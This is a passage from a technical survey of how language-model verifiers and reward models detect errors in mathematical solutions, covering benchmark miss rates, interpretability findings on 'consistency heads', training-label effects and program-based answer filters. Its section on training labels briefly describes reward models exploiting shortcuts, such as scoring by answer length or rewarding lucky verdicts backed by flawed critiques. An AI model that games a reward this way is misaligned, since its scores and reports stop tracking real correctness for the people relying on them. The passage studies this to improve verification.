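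They also trained a classifier to predict whether a model would find the mistake, and measured how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The kind of error accounted for 7% of the total contribution, the mistake's relative position in the solution for 13%, and the similarity between the reference and the solution up to the mistake for 18%. A verifier's record on calculation errors may therefore depend partly on where in a solution those errors tend to occur.

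### Rankings that change from model to model

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, report how often recent models miss each kind of error. Their benchmark has 3,595 natural solutions from 15 solvers to science questions and logic puzzles, about half of them wrong. Annotators marked the first wrong step in each wrong solution and classified the error. A factual error contradicts the question, a knowledge error introduces something false from outside the question, a computational error is a miscalculation, and a logical error is a conclusion that doesn't follow.

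The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions of each kind in which a verifier missed the first wrong step. Some verifiers then flagged a later step, and others accepted the whole solution. The general-purpose models ran without their thinking mode, which produces long reasoning before the answer.

| Verifier | Computational | Logical | Factual | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
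| Gemini-3.8-flash | 28.4 | 22.8 | 20.5 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.9 | 28.1 | 23.5 | 30.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 54.7 | 33.1 | 33.7 | 36.2 |
| Four process reward models, average | 54.7 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 67.2 |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2 miss calculation errors far more often than other kinds, the same pattern seen in 2024. DeepSeek-v3.2, by contrast, misses calculation errors least often. Gemini-3.8-flash and the process reward models do worst on knowledge errors, which the 2024 word problems hardly tested.

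Two features of the benchmark weaken the comparison between kinds of error. First, it contains only about 150 computational errors, so the 43.2% figure has a margin of error of about eight points. This is small enough to trust the gap for GPT-5.5, but not Gemini's gap between computational and logical errors. Second, about four fifths of the computational errors are in physics and chemistry, while a similar share of the logical errors are in logic puzzles, so a model that is weak at chemistry would look weak at arithmetic.

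A verifier can also have a low miss rate because it objects too early. GPT-5.5 flagged a correct step before the real mistake in 44% of the solutions with a logical error. It identified the exact step with the mistake in only 40% of the solutions with a logical error and 22% of those with a computational error, compared with 45% and 49% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

So one verifier's results don't reliably show which kinds of error another will miss most often. Where calculation errors matter, the chosen verifier needs to be tested on solutions with calculation errors deliberately added.

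### Correct solutions that verifiers reject

Verifiers also reject correct solutions, and they do so more often on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues sorted problems into four groups by how often their 15 models solved them. The set included 2,347 mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to competition questions. As the problems got easier, the share of correct solutions accepted (the true positive rate) rose steadily for verifiers of every family and size. The share of wrong solutions rejected (the true negative rate) showed no clear trend.

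Their case studies suggest that verifiers reject some correct solutions to hard problems because they often work out their own answer and compare it with the one in the solution. The verifier's own answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, and a correct solution then doesn't match it.

Verifiers can also mark a correct solution wrong when it uses an unusual method. *Ask-Before-Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a merchant choosing between 5,000 dollars of jewellery, expected to rise by 2.5%, and 8,000 dollars of electronic gadgets, expected to rise by 1.2%. The usual solution compares the two profits, 125 dollars and 96 dollars. Another correct solution calculates how much the gadgets would have to rise to match the jewellery's profit, which is 5,000 × 2.5% ÷ 8,000 ≈ 1.56%. This is more than 1.2%, so the jewellery is the better buy. GPT-4o marked this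 step as a calculation error, although it is correct.

One study tested ten models on usual and unusual solutions to 200 grade-school problems. Some solutions were correct and others had an injected error, and the models had to identify the location and type of any mistake. Accuracy was about seven percentage points lower on the unusual solutions, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 43.4%. Because the score combines results on correct and wrong solutions, it doesn't show how much of the drop came from models reporting errors in correct solutions.

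A reference solution helped, but much less when it followed a different method. On the unusual solutions, GPT-4o reached 73.8% with a reference that used the same method and 53.3% with one that used the conventional method. When no reference exists, a model can write one that follows the same method as the solution. It turns each step of the solution into a question, answers the questions itself and compares its answers with the original steps. This raised GPT-4o to 58.0% on the unusual solutions.

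### Why a strong solver's mistakes get through

Zhou and colleagues found the largest effects when they varied the solver. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong solution per problem from each solver. Nearly all verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the solver was stronger, and the same pattern appeared in questions of knowledge and of reasoning in ordinary language.

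How much a verifier's acceptance can be trusted depends heavily on how many wrong attempts it rejects. Suppose a solver gets 70% of its attempts right and the verifier accepts 95% of those. If the verifier rejects 68% of the wrong attempts, 87% of what it accepts is correct. If it rejects only 17%, 73% is correct, barely more than the 70% without a verifier.

In the cases that Zhou and colleagues examined, strong solvers made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it, while weak solvers contradicted themselves. A strong solver that divides $x^2 = 3x$ by $x$, as in the earlier example, can still substitute $x = 3$ and confirm that $9 = 9$. Its lines all agree, so the verifier would have to detect that $x = 0$ is missing. A weak solver might report $x = 3$ and two lines later give the answer as 6, a contradiction the verifier can reject without doing any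 algebra.

In the 2024 experiment on injected errors, the closed models detected more mistakes when the solution stopped at the wrong step than when it continued to a final answer. This is some indirect evidence that a consistent continuation makes a mistake less noticeable, although the difference could also arise because a longer text gives a verifier more to check.

Another explanation is that strong models make similar mistakes. If the verifier would have overlooked the same case as the model it is checking, its own answer matches the wrong one. This may be more likely for Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B because they come from the same developer. A verifier from another family might help with shared mistakes but not with well-hidden ones. The overall decline is consistent with both explanations.

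In these tests, when the solver was strong, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved the results only slightly more than using the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen2.5-72B as the solver, filtering with either verifier raised the share of correct solutions by at most ten percentage points.

### Right answers with unsound arguments

Some logical errors leave the final answer correct. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked mathematics graduates with competition experience to check solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Of 146 competition problems with a definite answer, the models answered 80.1% correctly but gave sound reasoning for only 39.7%. On the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 correct answers, none supported by a sound argument. Typical errors were guessing a general rule from a few examples, assuming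 the statement to be proved, and mishandling inequalities.

Automatic judges struggled to identify the flawed solutions. Gemini-2.0-flash got an $F_1$ of 75.9, calculated here from precision and recall with flawed solutions as the target. A judge that rejected every solution would have scored 75, because about 60% of the solutions to the 146 problems were flawed. When Gemini-2.0-flash judged each step separately, its score rose to 83.4.

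This weakness matters for proofs, where the argument itself has to be sound. Someone who needs only the final number can tolerate an unsound argument, at least if the number is easy to confirm another way.

### Proofs with steps that lack justification

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 verifiers on solutions to mostly open-ended olympiad problems. They collected 200 solutions from three of the strongest models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and paid experts to mark all 1,860 steps. The experts marked strictly, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without enough justification.

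GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps. Weaker verifiers mostly erred by accepting wrong steps. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy of 56.2% and its balanced $F_1$ imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only 14% of the wrong ones. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4 gives about 97% and 44%.

Pandit and colleagues examined ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model. It accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. It also accepted a step in which Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and covered numbers whose whole part is odd, but left out some whose whole part is even. Both steps read like ordinary proof-writing, and both are wrong because of what they leave out.

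Verifiers that did well on ProcessBench did badly here. The $F_1$ score for finding the first wrong step fell from 78.3 to 37.3 for the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, and from 58.0 to 2.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. Harder problems, stronger solvers and stricter marking could each explain part of the drop. Under this marking, a verifier loses credit for passing a true but poorly justified step, though that verdict would be acceptable for some purposes.

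How easily errors were caught also depended on which model made them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most difficulty with Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, so having Gemini check its own work would be a poor safeguard.

Longer reasoning improved detection. The open model gpt-oss-120B had a balanced $F_1$ of 74.6 on single steps at its highest reasoning setting and 61.5 at its lowest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Voting doesn't help when most of the checks miss the same gap.

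### Whether checking is easier than solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (ICLR 2026) found that models were often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, which included multiple-choice reasoning, program writing and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. They also missed local errors in solutions that were otherwise nearly correct, and a single wrong product in a calculation is an error of this type. Explicit judging criteria improved their accuracy.

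Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own olympiad solutions. Each model consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This result is compatible with the one from ICLR, though it looks like the opposite, because the comparison sets a low standard. If 60% of the steps in a solution are right, a verifier that accepts every step judges about 60% of them correctly and already equals the solver. Catching one error without raising a false alarm puts it ahead, so the result gives little reason to think that checking is easy.

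Zhou and colleagues found a strong correlation across 15 models between skill at solving problems and skill at verifying solutions, but it depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose with the verifier's own success rate. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65, however good the verifier was at solving. On easy problems, small differences in solving skill among the best solvers were associated with large differences in how well they verified.

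The relation between solving problems and finding mistakes in solutions nearly disappears when the two abilities are compared problem by problem. Srivatsa and colleagues found at most a weak association for any of their six models. Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved 87% of the PRM800K problems, the best result in the group, but found the first wrong step in only 22% of the solutions. On the grade-school set, giving it a reference solution reduced its accuracy from 45% to 30%. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is a reason to shortlist a model as a verifier, but it can't replace a test of verification.

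### What models of 2026 catch

The detection rates from 2024 and 2025 are for models that have since been overtaken. Sun and colleagues tested newer models on ProcessBench and on their own benchmark, LSR-Ben, with thinking mode off and on. LSR-Ben uses the same task and $F_1$ score as ProcessBench, and its columns in the table show averages over nine subjects.

| Verifier | ProcessBench, thinking off | ProcessBench, thinking on | LSR-Ben, thinking off | LSR-Ben, thinking on |
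|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 84.4 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 | 36.7 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 | 29.3 | 32.5 |

A good general-purpose model now finds most natural errors in mathematics and can locate them exactly. Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4. If it did equally well on wrong and correct solutions, it identified the exact step containing the error in 84% of the wrong ones and accepted 84% of the correct ones. The best process reward model in the comparison, which was trained specifically to check mathematics, scored 78.3.

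Thinking mode helped GPT-5.5 and the small Qwen models a great deal but barely helped Gemini-3.8-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2. The prompt asked for a step-by-step review even with the mode off, so some models may already have written out part of their checking. Sun and colleagues do not separate the thinking-mode results by kind of error, so it is unknown whether thinking removes GPT-5.5's weakness with calculations.

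The ProcessBench scores probably overstate how well these models judge current work, because its solutions come from the weaker solvers of 2024. But the tested version of GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and later models may well do better.

The LSR-Ben results imply that, with thinking off, GPT-5.5 rejected at least 82% of the wrong solutions, sometimes for the wrong reason, and accepted about 69% of the correct ones. Gemini-3.8-flash rejected at least 76% and accepted about 87%. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, nearly four in five of the solutions each model accepted would be correct, but GPT-5.5 would reject more than twice as many correct solutions as Gemini-3.8-flash.

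## Why a model can do a sum and still fail to check it

A verifier can miss a calculation error even when it can do the calculation. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied four small models that added pairs of single digits perfectly, yet usually accepted a wrong sum if the final answer repeated it. They attribute this to the models comparing the numbers in a solution before working out what the sum should be.

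### How a sum takes shape inside a model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates that state in a series of layers. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the model that Bertolazzi and colleagues describe in most detail, has 28 layers. In each layer, attention heads (12 in this model) carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward network transforms the state of each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the state of the final token to predict the next token.

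The layers run in a fixed order, so a head in layer 12 can use only what the layers below it have produced. If the model doesn't work out a sum until layer 22, that head can't use the result.

Models seem to compute sums in their later layers. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) summarises experiments by Stolfo and colleagues in which the first layers processed the numbers and operators, attention heads carried this information to the last token, and feed-forward networks in late layers computed the result. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) traced a calculation whose answer was 7. Information about the two input numbers arrived between layers 12 and 17. The digits 3, 4, 6 and 1 appeared in layers 17 to 21, and the 7 appeared only between layers 22 and 27.

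### Jane's apples

Bertolazzi and colleagues gave each model a short word problem, a worked solution and an unfinished sentence, "The above reasoning is", which the model had to complete with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". In their example, the solution adds 5 and 8 to find how many apples Jane has. It can go wrong in three ways:

- 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples.
- 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples.
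- 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples.

Only the third version requires the model to do the sum, because its two numbers agree.

The team paired each wrong solution with a correct one and gave credit only if the model judged both correctly. A model that accepted everything would score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score 25%. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly, averaged over eight wordings of the problem.

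| Verifier | Wrong sum only | Wrong final answer only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

All four models predicted the results of the same sums correctly every time, but three of them did worse than random guessing on the repeated error. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for instance, strongly tended to call these wrong solutions valid.

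The version of Qwen with extra mathematical training was the worst of the four models when the numbers agreed, although it was almost perfect when they disagreed. The extra training may have made it better at comparing numbers without teaching it to recalculate them, but one pair of models is weak evidence for this.

### Heads that compare two numbers

Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a model produce the verdict. They run the model on two nearly identical prompts, save some internal values from one run and insert them into the other. If the output changes, those values influence it. Testing every connection this way takes too long, so Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated each connection's effect with a faster approximation. For each model and prompt wording, about 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the model's preference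 between "valid" and "invalid". Most were in the middle layers, at the token where the final answer appears.

Several of these connections involve attention heads that respond to matching digits. One such head is in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which splits 16 into two tokens, 1 and 6. When the sum was 16 and the final answer was 13, the head strongly linked the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. When both numbers were 16 or both were 13, it linked both pairs of digits. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads and found some in every model they studied.

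They then tested whether the heads affect the verdict. While Qwen-2.5-1.5B was processing a solution with 16 in both places, they replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from a solution where only the sum was wrong. The model then caught many more of the repeated errors, and the other three models also improved significantly. The experiment shows that these heads can change the verdict, but not how much they normally contribute to it, because the team multiplied the inserted patterns by more than three.

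The team built the map of connections from pairs that the models had judged correctly, so it may show how a model catches some errors without explaining why it misses others. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found a similar limit when they tested maps of this kind for GPT-2 small on a task about choosing the right name in a sentence. The maps reproduced at least 97% of the model's correct choices but only 11–42% of its wrong ones. The experiment with the six heads is stronger evidence because it changed the model's verdict on errors the model had missed.

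### The right sum, several layers too late

Bertolazzi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the correct sum from the model's hidden states while it processed solutions with the repeated error. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers. The six consistency heads make their comparison in layers 12 and 13, before the correct sum is readable.

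If this timing is the problem, supplying the sum earlier should help. The team took the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and added it to the state in layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on the repeated error rose from 12% to roughly 93%, and accuracy on solutions with only a wrong sum hardly fell. The score counts pairs, so merely pushing the model towards "invalid" should not have produced this gain.

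The choice of tokens suggests how the repair works. At the 1 in 16, the model's late layers predict the next digit, which should be 3. Adding the state from those layers at the 6 puts the expected digit and the written digit at the same token, early enough for the middle layers to use both.

The same kind of repair greatly improved two of the other models but helped Llama-3.2-3B only modestly. The probe evidence for the timing explanation is also mixed. In Phi-3-Mini, which caught the most repeated errors, probes could already decode the correct sum from the middle layers with some success, which fits the explanation. But they also had moderate success in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught the fewest.

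These models could avoid the mistake with their current architecture. The verdict comes several tokens after the sum, and at that point an attention head in layer 23 or above could compare the sum the model computed with the written one. The models apparently did not learn to do this, so different training might fix the problem.

The experiments cover only sums between 10 and 18, models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and verdicts given without written checking. They do not show what happens with sums that a model cannot do without writing out the steps, where late timing is not the only obstacle.

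### Evidence from harder sums and larger models

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes to read the first digit of the correct sum from Gemma 2 2B's hidden states during three-digit addition. In the last few layers, the probes were right more than 90% of the time, although half of the model's own answers in the data were wrong. The probes do not seem to have added the two input numbers themselves, because the inputs were already easy to read in layer 5, where the probes could not yet find the sum. The researchers conclude that the late layers hold partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the model sometimes fails to use when it writes its answer. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) also reports that the signals needed for a correct digit can survive in the final layer when the model writes the wrong digit.

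Larger models also calculate in their late layers. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied errors in which five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters wrote a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, in the middle of a longer calculation. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B did every product and sum correctly but got 323 instead of 83 because it wrote one wrong sign. The push towards the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70–100% of the errors, depending on the model and the task. Four of the five models also settled the sign late in most of 48 plain subtractions, which they almost always got right.

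This supports only half of the explanation for larger models, because the study looked only at how they write a calculation. No one has tested whether their checking also happens too early.

The study also suggests that one repair may not work for every model. Changing a single direction in the hidden state reversed 13 of 14 sign errors by Llama-3.3-70B in calculus problems. The same method reversed almost none of Phi-4's, even though both models determine the sign at a similar depth.

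Models have a similar problem with questions that combine two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete this one, the model has to identify John Lennon, then Yoko Ono. Some models could recall both facts separately but failed to combine them. In up to 66% of these failures, moving a hidden state from a later layer to an earlier one produced the right answer. That figure is an upper bound because it counts a failure as corrected if any choice of layers worked.

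Biran and colleagues argue that the model retrieves the first fact too late to use the layers that hold the second. However, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that in chains of three or four facts, the final answer was often readable before the intermediate ones. So a successful repair does not prove that the steps happen in a fixed order. For sums, the probes provide separate evidence about timing.

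### Why writing out the calculation could help

If the verifier writes "5 + 8 = 13" before giving its verdict, the 13 becomes part of the text, so even the first layer can read it at every later token. The consistency heads can then compare it with the solution's 16 and find the mismatch. Like the experimental repair, writing out the sum makes a result from the late layers available to the early ones. *Back Attention* (2025) proposes building this connection into the model by letting lower layers read the states of higher ones.

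*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how one model checks its work. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to combine numbers into a target, for example to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model writes out attempts one by one, each with its result, and marks whether each one works. Certain attention heads connect the written result with the target in the question. When the researchers switched off three of the model's 576 heads, the model almost always failed to recognise a correct result.

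The test was repeated on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this time with 351 attention heads switched off. The model usually rejected the correct result at first, but its longer writing gave it a second chance to check, and it wrote "Wait" and corrected itself.

The question included the target, so both models only had to compare two numbers. A verifier of ordinary solutions has no target and must work out the correct number itself. If it copies the 16 into its own check instead of recalculating it, the numbers will match even if the 16 is wrong.

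Even reasoning models may not use all the information they have. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether an intermediate answer was correct. Stopping the model once the probe classified an answer as correct reduced token use by 24% with no loss of accuracy. But the probe could also predict correctness before the answer was complete, so it may partly have detected easy problems, as the probe that Bulut rebuilt did.

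The timing explanation fits less well for Math-Rev, the verifier behind the 2024 claim. Its score comes from token probabilities, which the model calculates after its late layers have finished. If a solution says "5 + 8 = 16", a model that can do the sum should give the 6 a very low probability. If Math-Rev missed calculation errors, the more likely reason is that it failed to compute the values in one pass, or that one token's low probability had little effect on the average over a long solution.

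### Do reward models only check for consistency?

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, argue that trained reward models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it is correct. They tested one outcome reward model and three process reward models by removing the question, swapping it for another, changing its numbers or deleting part of the solution.

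The table shows how well the reward models then chose among solutions, measured as average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. The Llama solver made 8 attempts per problem and the Qwen solver made 16.

| Solver and reward model | No reward model | Full input | Question removed | Question swapped | Second half of steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, outcome model (8B) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
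| Llama 1B, process model (8B) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 7B, process model (1.5B) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen 7B, process model (7B) | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 64.5 |

Xu and colleagues stress that the reward models lost little when they weren't shown the question. For the Qwen solver, leaving out the question lowered accuracy by less than half a point, but using a reward model had raised it by only two or three points. For the Llama solver, it removed about a quarter of the gain. So the question matters, but the reward models kept most of their usefulness without it.

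This result is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because solutions usually repeat the numbers they use. Checking whether 5 + 8 is 16, for example, doesn't require the question. A verifier that only checked calculations, and checked them all correctly, would also do just as well without the question.

On the grade-school problems, changing the numbers in the question affected the scores more than removing the question or swapping it for another did. That shows the models compare the solution's numbers with the question's, which would help them catch miscopied values. They are also right to give a lower score when the numbers change, because the solution no longer answers the question.

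The study therefore supports the narrower claim that agreement among the parts of the input strongly affects the score. It did not include solutions that carry a wrong calculation through to the end, so it doesn't show whether these reward models would accept Jane's 16 apples.

Other studies support parts of this explanation. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) changed solutions without affecting their correctness and found that the scores of five process reward models shifted, each in its own pattern. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges with up to 26 billion parameters accepted 78–99% of solutions after researchers deleted a required step. Accepting these solutions is often defensible because a reader can infer the missing step, but judges that look for contradictions would also be expected to accept them, since deleting a step doesn't introduce one.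 The largest judge flagged 29% of the solutions with an invented fact, compared with 2% of intact ones. The study has no comparison with known arithmetic errors.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that, in the formats it tested, models' answers depended far more on the last stated answer than on the steps in the middle. It suggests, but does not show, that process reward models may also reward a step for agreeing with the final answer.

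### What the training labels teach

Training may explain why verifiers learn to compare numbers without recalculating them. An outcome reward model learns from one label per solution, $c = 1$ for correct and $c = 0$ for wrong. Xu and colleagues give the usual loss, which for a single solution is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,c \log r(x,y) + (1-c)\log\big(1 - r(x,y)\big)\big]$$

If the model gives the solution with 16 apples a score of 0.9, the loss is $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$. Training reduces the loss by lowering the score, but the label does not identify "5 + 8 = 16" as the error. The model can lower the score by relying on any feature that tends to appear in wrong solutions, such as clumsy wording or inconsistent numbers.

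A shortcut of this kind can work well in training. *RRM* (2024) notes that if people prefer the longer answer in 80% of cases, a reward model trained on their preferences can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. Similarly, if calculation errors make up about 13% of the mistakes, as in Srivatsa and colleagues' grade-school solutions, a verifier that caught all the other kinds of mistake would still reject about 87% of the wrong solutions, so it would gain little more from learning to recalculate.

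Near-misses, which differ from a correct solution only in one wrong value and its consequences, would make the shortcut fail. They would be especially useful for training verifiers on pairs, as with Math-Rev. If two solutions have the same length and the same text up to the wrong number, the tokens before that number contribute equally to both scores and cancel out, so the training signal comes only from the wrong number and what follows it. Liang and colleagues instead paired correct and wrong solutions at random, so most pairs probably differed in many other ways. Near-misses may be rare in training data, but none of these papers counts them.

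Generative verifiers have a related problem if training rewards them only for the right verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) examined models that wrote a critique of two responses and then chose the better one. The rate of correct choices with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were very rare when models solved mathematics problems from MATH-500, probably because a choice between two responses is easier to get right by luck. A verdict of "correct" or "wrong" is just as easy to guess as that choice, so rewarding the verdict alone could reinforce bad checking.

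Labelling each step tells the model where the error is. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which rewarding each step gave much more reliable arithmetic than rewarding only the final answer. But those studies tested models that solve problems, and the process reward models tested on LSR-Ben still missed more than half of the computational errors. Such models usually score a step without writing anything first, so even one trained on perfect labels would have to learn to finish the sum internally before comparing the result with the number in the step.

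## Recomputing the numbers to catch calculation errors

A verifier that writes out its checking can still make an arithmetic mistake, or copy the solution's figure instead of recomputing it. Most remedies for calculation errors therefore have a language model write a program and a computer run it, which gives the correct result as long as the program contains the right calculation. How well these remedies work depends mainly on how the model turns the solution into code.

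### Translating a solution into a program

Liang and colleagues put a filter of this kind in front of Math-Rev, their likelihood-scored verifier. A second model, DeepseekV2-chat-Lite, takes the question and a written solution and translates the solution into a Python program. If running the program gives a different result from the solution's final answer, the filter drops the solution. Math-Rev then scores the remaining solutions.

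One wrong solution to Tim's streaming problem sets up the bundle correctly but states that 20 × 0.8 = 18, so it reports a saving of 32 dollars. The program computes 20 × 0.8 instead of copying the 18, so it gets 16 dollars for the bundle and 34 for the saving. Because the answers differ, the filter drops the solution. The other wrong solution discounts 10 dollars instead of 20. A faithful program also multiplies 10 by 0.8 and gets the same 42 dollars, so that solution passes.

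A program with a wrong price in it still runs, although Liang and colleagues expected logical errors to make the program crash. Some logical errors may do so.

### How much a match tells the user

Liang and colleagues tested the filter on 50,000 correct and 50,000 wrong solutions from Math-Rev's training data. It kept 90.1% of the correct solutions and 20.3% of the wrong ones. With these rates, the precision formula from earlier gives the chance that a matching solution is right, and the same reasoning gives the chance that a dropped solution was right.

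| Share of solutions that were right before filtering | Chance that a kept solution is right | Chance that a dropped solution was right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.53 |

When the solver is weak, a matching answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but almost all the solutions the filter drops are wrong. A match from a strong solver is nearly conclusive, but once the solver is right more than about 89% of the time, the filter drops more correct solutions than wrong ones.

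*Not All Votes Count!* (Toh, Ghosal and Poria, 2024) tested the same idea at about the same time, but used a majority vote after the filter instead of a trained verifier. On a smaller sample, the filter kept 97.3% of the correct solutions but also 33.9% of the wrong ones. If half the solutions are correct, one that passes the filter has a 74% chance of being correct. The two teams used different translators and solutions, so neither pair of rates will transfer exactly to another system.

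### Which mistakes the filter removes

Toh and colleagues also sorted mistakes by hand on 50 grade-school problems that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model got wrong both with a plain vote and with the filter. Calculation errors made up 20% of the mistakes under the plain vote and none under the filter. Misunderstandings rose from 68% to 82% of the mistakes, and missing steps from 12% to 18%. With only 50 problems, the true share of calculation errors after filtering could be a few per cent, but this is the most direct evidence that the method removes the errors it was designed to catch.

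The filters must also be rejecting many solutions with other kinds of mistakes, because calculation errors were only a fifth of the mistakes in this sample, yet the two filters rejected 66% and 80% of wrong solutions. Some of the programs may have crashed. More often, the translator, which was given the question, probably departed from the solution and wrote a program that solved the problem correctly. In one of Toh and colleagues' examples, a solution counted three zebras where there were four, and the program used four. A filter that works this way depends on the translator's skill at mathematics. Toh and colleagues used a model with 3.8 billion parameters to translate grade-school solutions but needed GPT-4o for competition problems.

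### Gains for weak solvers, and correct solutions lost

The table shows how the filter changed Liang and colleagues' results when Math-Rev chose the answer. The last two columns give the share of problems with at least one correct solution to choose from, before and after filtering. The "before" figures in those columns were calculated from the relative changes in the paper.

| Solver and problems | Math-Rev alone | With filter | Some correct solution, before | Some correct solution, after |
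|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 75.2 | 78.0 | 92.3 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 7B, GSM8K | 75.1 | 78.5 | 85.5 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 95.2 | 95.3 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| Gemma 7B, MATH500 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 57.2 | 51.6 |
| Phi-3 14B, MATH500 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH500 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 87.0 | 76.0 |

The weak solvers gained three to six points. Llama 3 70B gained almost nothing on GSM8K, and Phi-3 lost 0.8 points on MATH500, or four of the 500 problems. Liang and colleagues conclude that the filter helps less as solvers get stronger. That holds on GSM8K, but on MATH500 the solver with the highest single-attempt accuracy gained four points.

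On MATH500, the filter removed every correct solution to 11% of the problems for Llama 3 70B, leaving the verifier no correct solution to choose. Toh and colleagues' version partly guards against this by taking a vote among the rejected solutions when none pass.

The large gains for weak solvers have limited practical value. Toh and colleagues' filter raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 41.3% to 59.5%, but Phi-3-mini, the model that translated its solutions, could solve 86% of those problems in a single attempt, so anyone who can run Phi-3-mini would do better to have it solve the problems. When Phi-3-mini translated its own solutions, the gain over the best plain vote was 0.9 points.

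Liang and colleagues compared translation with solving each problem afresh. They had the same second model write its own program for each problem and dropped the solutions that disagreed with that program. In another variant, the model read each solution and commented on whether it was correct. Translation gave better average results than both alternatives on both problem sets. They suggest that translating a solution takes less reasoning than solving the problem or judging the solution. This is plausible for a second model that often fails to solve the problems on its own. With a stronger model, solving afresh might work better than translation, because a fresh solution doesn't inherit mistakes in the original set-up, but the comparison covered only one model.

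### Checking longer and longer sums

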